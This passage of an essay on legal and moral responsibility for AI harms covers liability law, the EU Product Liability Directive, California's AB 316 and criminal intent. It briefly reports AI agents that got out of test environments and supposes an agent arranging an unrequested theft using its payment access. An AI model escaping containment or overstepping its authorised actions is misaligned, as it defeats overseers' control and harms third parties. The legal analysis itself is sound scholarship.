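Real people are less deferential. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot, which made them hard to tell apart by eye. Every student worked with two systems, which classified 69 and 87 per cent of items correctly.

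| Student's own judgement | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Good | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Good | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were quite good except for students who had poor judgement and an accurate system. These students' share was almost four times what it should have been, and on average they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. So a larger human share doesn't necessarily mean better control over the odds of a good result.

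Douer and Meyer's measure describes what people contribute, which may be much less than what they could do, so a higher score doesn't mean more power either. An operator who approves everything scores 0, although she could have refused every time. One who tosses a coin and never looks at the recommendation scores 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator may get the blame for harms to which she contributed very little. Her small contribution seems a good reason not to blame her, but it isn't evidence of a power gap, because she had the final decision.

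The objection has to be that her final decision was worth little without knowledge. An operator who has no information apart from the machine's recommendation can choose either result, but, like Bob, she can't tell which is right. She does know, though, that if she refuses every time, the weapon will never kill a civilian by mistake.

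## What the law does when control is partial

Courts often have to decide who pays for a harm that nobody fully controlled, so liability is an imperfect guide to who had power over an AI system's harms. Of the two main kinds of liability, fault-based and strict, only fault-based liability is fairly good evidence that the person who pays had some control. Under either kind, someone may have had control even if nobody has to pay, so the absence of liability doesn't establish a power gap.

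### Fault and strict liability

Suppose a landlord has an AI agent run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to keep the bills down. On a freezing night, one flat is using almost no electricity, so the agent treats it as empty and turns off the heating there. Elsa, the tenant, has gone to bed early. By morning she has hypothermia, and she spends a week in hospital.

Under *fault liability*, people must pay Elsa only if they were careless. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. A court considers what the landlord and the developer could have foreseen, and what they could reasonably have done about it. These two questions roughly match the philosophers' knowledge and control conditions.

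Nobody foresaw that the agent would mistake a flat with a sleeping tenant for an empty one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says this is no excuse, because courts ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. In one case it cites, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that no one could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

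Anyone can also foresee that a heating system that goes wrong in January may leave somebody dangerously cold. So Matthias's point that the maker couldn't predict the machine's specific behaviour would not be enough to defeat Elsa's claim. Reed, Austria and colleagues are less confident about foreseeability in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Elsa's case is easy because cold is the obvious danger with heating. If the agent had instead saved money by cancelling the building's fire insurance, the landlord could more easily argue that she couldn't have expected that kind of harm.

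Under *strict liability*, Elsa doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In a product liability claim, she normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect, so a kettle isn't defective just because someone scalds a hand with it.

The table gives four versions of Elsa's case, assuming that the agent was defective in all of them.

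| Version of the case | Who pays under fault liability | Who pays under the EU's product liability rules |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord ignored an instruction to set a minimum temperature | The landlord | The developer |
| The developer carelessly failed to test the agent on flats that use little electricity | The developer | The developer |
| The landlord and the developer both took reasonable care | Nobody | The developer |
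| Nobody anywhere could have discovered the defect | Nobody | Nobody, unless national law removes this defence |

In all four versions, the landlord could have kept her old thermostat and the developer could have kept the agent off the market, so there is never a power gap. But in two versions nobody is liable for carelessness, and in one of those nobody is liable at all.

### The manufacturer's control after the sale

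The rules in the table's last column come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states had until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, but five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

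The final draft of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Its preamble addresses Matthias's problem, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The elevator's maker could therefore no longer escape liability because the elevator had changed its own parameters.

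The executive on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because the Directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of personal data, not purely financial losses. It doesn't cover discrimination either, so it wouldn't help Maas's loan applicants. These limits don't depend on how much control the manufacturer or the bank had.

Control affects how long a manufacturer stays liable for new defects. Traditionally, manufacturers could defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left the factory. Under the new rules, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update that was within their control. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, even if it never does.

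This is an odd notion of control. If Elsa's developer knew about the fault and could have corrected it overnight, the ability to send updates was a real power to protect her. If nobody yet knew about the fault, the developer was in the same position as the caretaker with the switch. Legally, the developer had control in both cases, because the Directive in effect presumes control from the ability to update.

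A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Lukes's cigarette companies could have used this defence until the dangers of smoking became discoverable. Member states may remove the defence for some kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

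Others may have to pay even though they had no control over the defect. If the developer is outside the EU, whoever imports the agent is liable as well. An importer can decide not to bring the agent into Europe, but may be unable to repair it. If no liable business in the EU can be identified, a shop can be liable when it fails to tell Elsa within a month who supplied the product. The shop would pay so that Elsa has somebody within reach to claim from, not because it could have kept her flat warm.

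The Directive also addresses part of the problem of many hands. Suppose the agent relied on a defective language model from another company. Elsa could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to settle their shares. She also wouldn't have to explain how the model worked. If the case is too technical for her to prove the defect, she may need to show only that a defect is likely, and the companies then have to prove otherwise. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

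A product normally stops giving rise to claims after ten years on the market, though the limit is longer for injuries that take years to appear. If the agent turned off Elsa's heating in its eleventh year on the market, she would get nothing under the Directive, even if the developer was still sending weekly updates. The developer would have the same power over the heating as in the ninth year, when it would have had to pay.

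### The defence that the machine did it

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46* and took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system did so autonomously.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, no defendant had yet won with this argument. Air Canada had tried a similar one after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

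The final text of AB 316 makes clear that defendants may still present evidence about who or what caused a harm, which business groups had worried the law would also bar. Defendants can argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Plaintiffs still have to prove everything they had to prove before.

So if Elsa lived in California, her landlord could not defend herself by saying, "The agent decided to turn off the heating." The landlord could still argue that no reasonable landlord would have expected it to. In terms of Matthias's argument, a defendant can no longer infer her innocence from the machine's autonomy alone. She has to show why that autonomy made the harm unforeseeable, and a court may well disagree. AB 316 therefore neither presumes that anyone had control nor makes anyone liable without it. In a negligence case, liability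 still depends on what people could foresee and prevent. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

The ban may still affect how people judge a case. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user much less when the idea of hacking came from the AI system. A lawyer in California can no longer argue to jurors that the system alone was responsible, although they may still think so.

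### Answering to a regulator

Regulators can fine people or order them to change what they do, even if no victim sues. Reed and colleagues distinguish duties to take care from duties to achieve an outcome. A duty to take care raises the same questions about foresight as fault liability. A duty to achieve an outcome looks much stricter, because in theory the reason for failing doesn't matter.

European data protection law imposes duties of the stricter kind. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its results. The authority's control was indirect, and the regulator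 saw no need to find an official who had chosen each victim.

These duties are less absolute in practice than they look, because regulators issue guidance and tend to be lenient with organisations that follow it. Reed and colleagues think the result is closer to "due diligence", a higher standard than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

Reed and colleagues also object that regulators usually concentrate on the organisation using an AI agent. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know those weaknesses. If the agent breaks the rules, the bank may be liable for risks that it could neither understand nor control. This is a good argument for making developers share the burden and pass on what they know. But the bank still had indirect control, and Reed and colleagues themselves recommend technical limits on an agent's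 freedom to act.

The European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after some of their AI agents got out of test environments, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The companies did not choose this outcome, but they had chosen how to test and contain the agents. By early December 2026 the Commission was assessing their replies and might open formal investigations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The companies are having to account for what happened, whether or not they turn out to be liable or deserve blame.

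The Product Liability Directive would do little to help the victims of such an escape. A developer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it neither put the agent on the market nor put it into service, and only individuals can claim, not businesses. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 about bringing them back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wanted a law that covers testing and development, while centre-right members thought the AI Act was enough. Victims may still be able to sue for carelessness under national law. If they can't, a new law could close that liability gap without changing what any company is able to do, so the gap is poor evidence of a power gap.

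### Criminal intent

Gaps are more likely in criminal law, because many serious crimes require a guilty mind. It is usually not enough that the defendant should have known better. Elsa's landlord may have been careless enough to owe compensation, but she didn't intend to hurt anyone.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a harder case, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent hires people online to do something criminal. For example, a shopkeeper tells her agent to recover an unpaid debt, and the agent pays a courier to pick up a laptop from the debtor's porch. The courier thinks he is collecting a return. Normally, a person who tricks someone else into taking goods is guilty of theft, and the unwitting helper is called an "innocent agent". Here, software arranged a theft that the shopkeeper never asked for, and software cannot be guilty of a crime under current law.

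Perhaps nobody is guilty, but several people could have prevented the theft. The agent could hire the courier only because the shopkeeper had given it a way to pay him. She could have required it to ask her before spending money, and the developer could have built in that requirement. If none of them was even reckless, there is a responsibility gap in criminal law but no power gap.

In 2021 a man told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a human who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. The man was responsible for his own actions, so the responsibility gap concerns only the encouragement. Nobody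 was guilty of that, even though the chatbot's developer had some power over how it replied to people who talked about murder.

The paper proposes several new offences. Users who deliberately get round an agent's safeguards would be guilty on the basis of intent. Users and hired helpers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable for some harms to the public. A shopkeeper who had already seen her agent arrange a theft and let the agent carry on would be liable for *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

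Recklessness seems a better basis for punishment than strict liability. Making a careful developer pay Elsa's hospital bill spreads the cost of an accident, but a court that convicts the developer of a crime also declares that the developer did wrong. If that declaration is false, the court has closed the responsibility gap by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. Strict criminal liability is easier to defend for minor offences that carry only a fine, because convictions for them express little blame.

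### What a duty to pay can change

The law sometimes places liability on something that controls nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for the harm it caused. The ship is not at fault, but the court can reach it in the harbour even when its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies.

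Leibo and colleagues suggest treating some AI agents in the same way. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, a court could seize its money. The victim may have no human to sue, but this need not be a power gap, because somebody runs those servers and can switch them off.

The preamble to the Product Liability Directive likewise justifies strict liability as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, and doesn't claim that manufacturers can prevent every defect. But making them pay can give them a reason to prevent more of them. Suppose that the fault in Elsa's heating agent injures ten tenants a year, at a cost of €30,000 each, or €300,000 in total. A safeguard that would prevent all ten injuries might be cheap or expensive:

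| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Under fault liability | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | The developer adds it, because leaving it out would be careless | The developer adds it, because paying for the injuries costs more |
| €1,000,000 | The developer leaves it out, and the tenants bear the €300,000 | The developer leaves it out and pays the €300,000 |

This assumes that courts judge carelessness only by comparing costs, which is too simple, although Blycha and colleagues do say that courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. In the second row, strict liability makes the developer pay €300,000 a year even though it has done nothing careless, so paying isn't evidence of fault. Paying does give the developer a good reason to look for a cheaper safeguard, a reason it wouldn't have if the tenants bore the loss. If it finds one, it will have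 more control over the harm than when it started paying.

Liability can also discourage control. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that an organisation knew about a problem, while one that hardly monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance. They write that if liability depends on knowledge, organisations "will naturally prefer ignorance". Courts can partly prevent this by asking what the organisation *should* have known.

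The Product Liability Directive may give manufacturers a different temptation, to give up the ability to update their software. A manufacturer stays responsible for new software defects as long as it can send updates, so giving up that ability could limit its liability. It would still be liable for any defect present at the time of sale, and customers may not want software that nobody can repair. But a developer that cared only about limiting its liability might prefer less control over its systems.

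Other developers will buy insurance, which pays victims but makes no one safer unless the insurer demands precautions. Elsa's developer might do better by adding a minimum temperature that the agent can't override. That would protect tenants the following winter, but we can't infer from the developer's obligation to pay Elsa whether it could have kept her warm.
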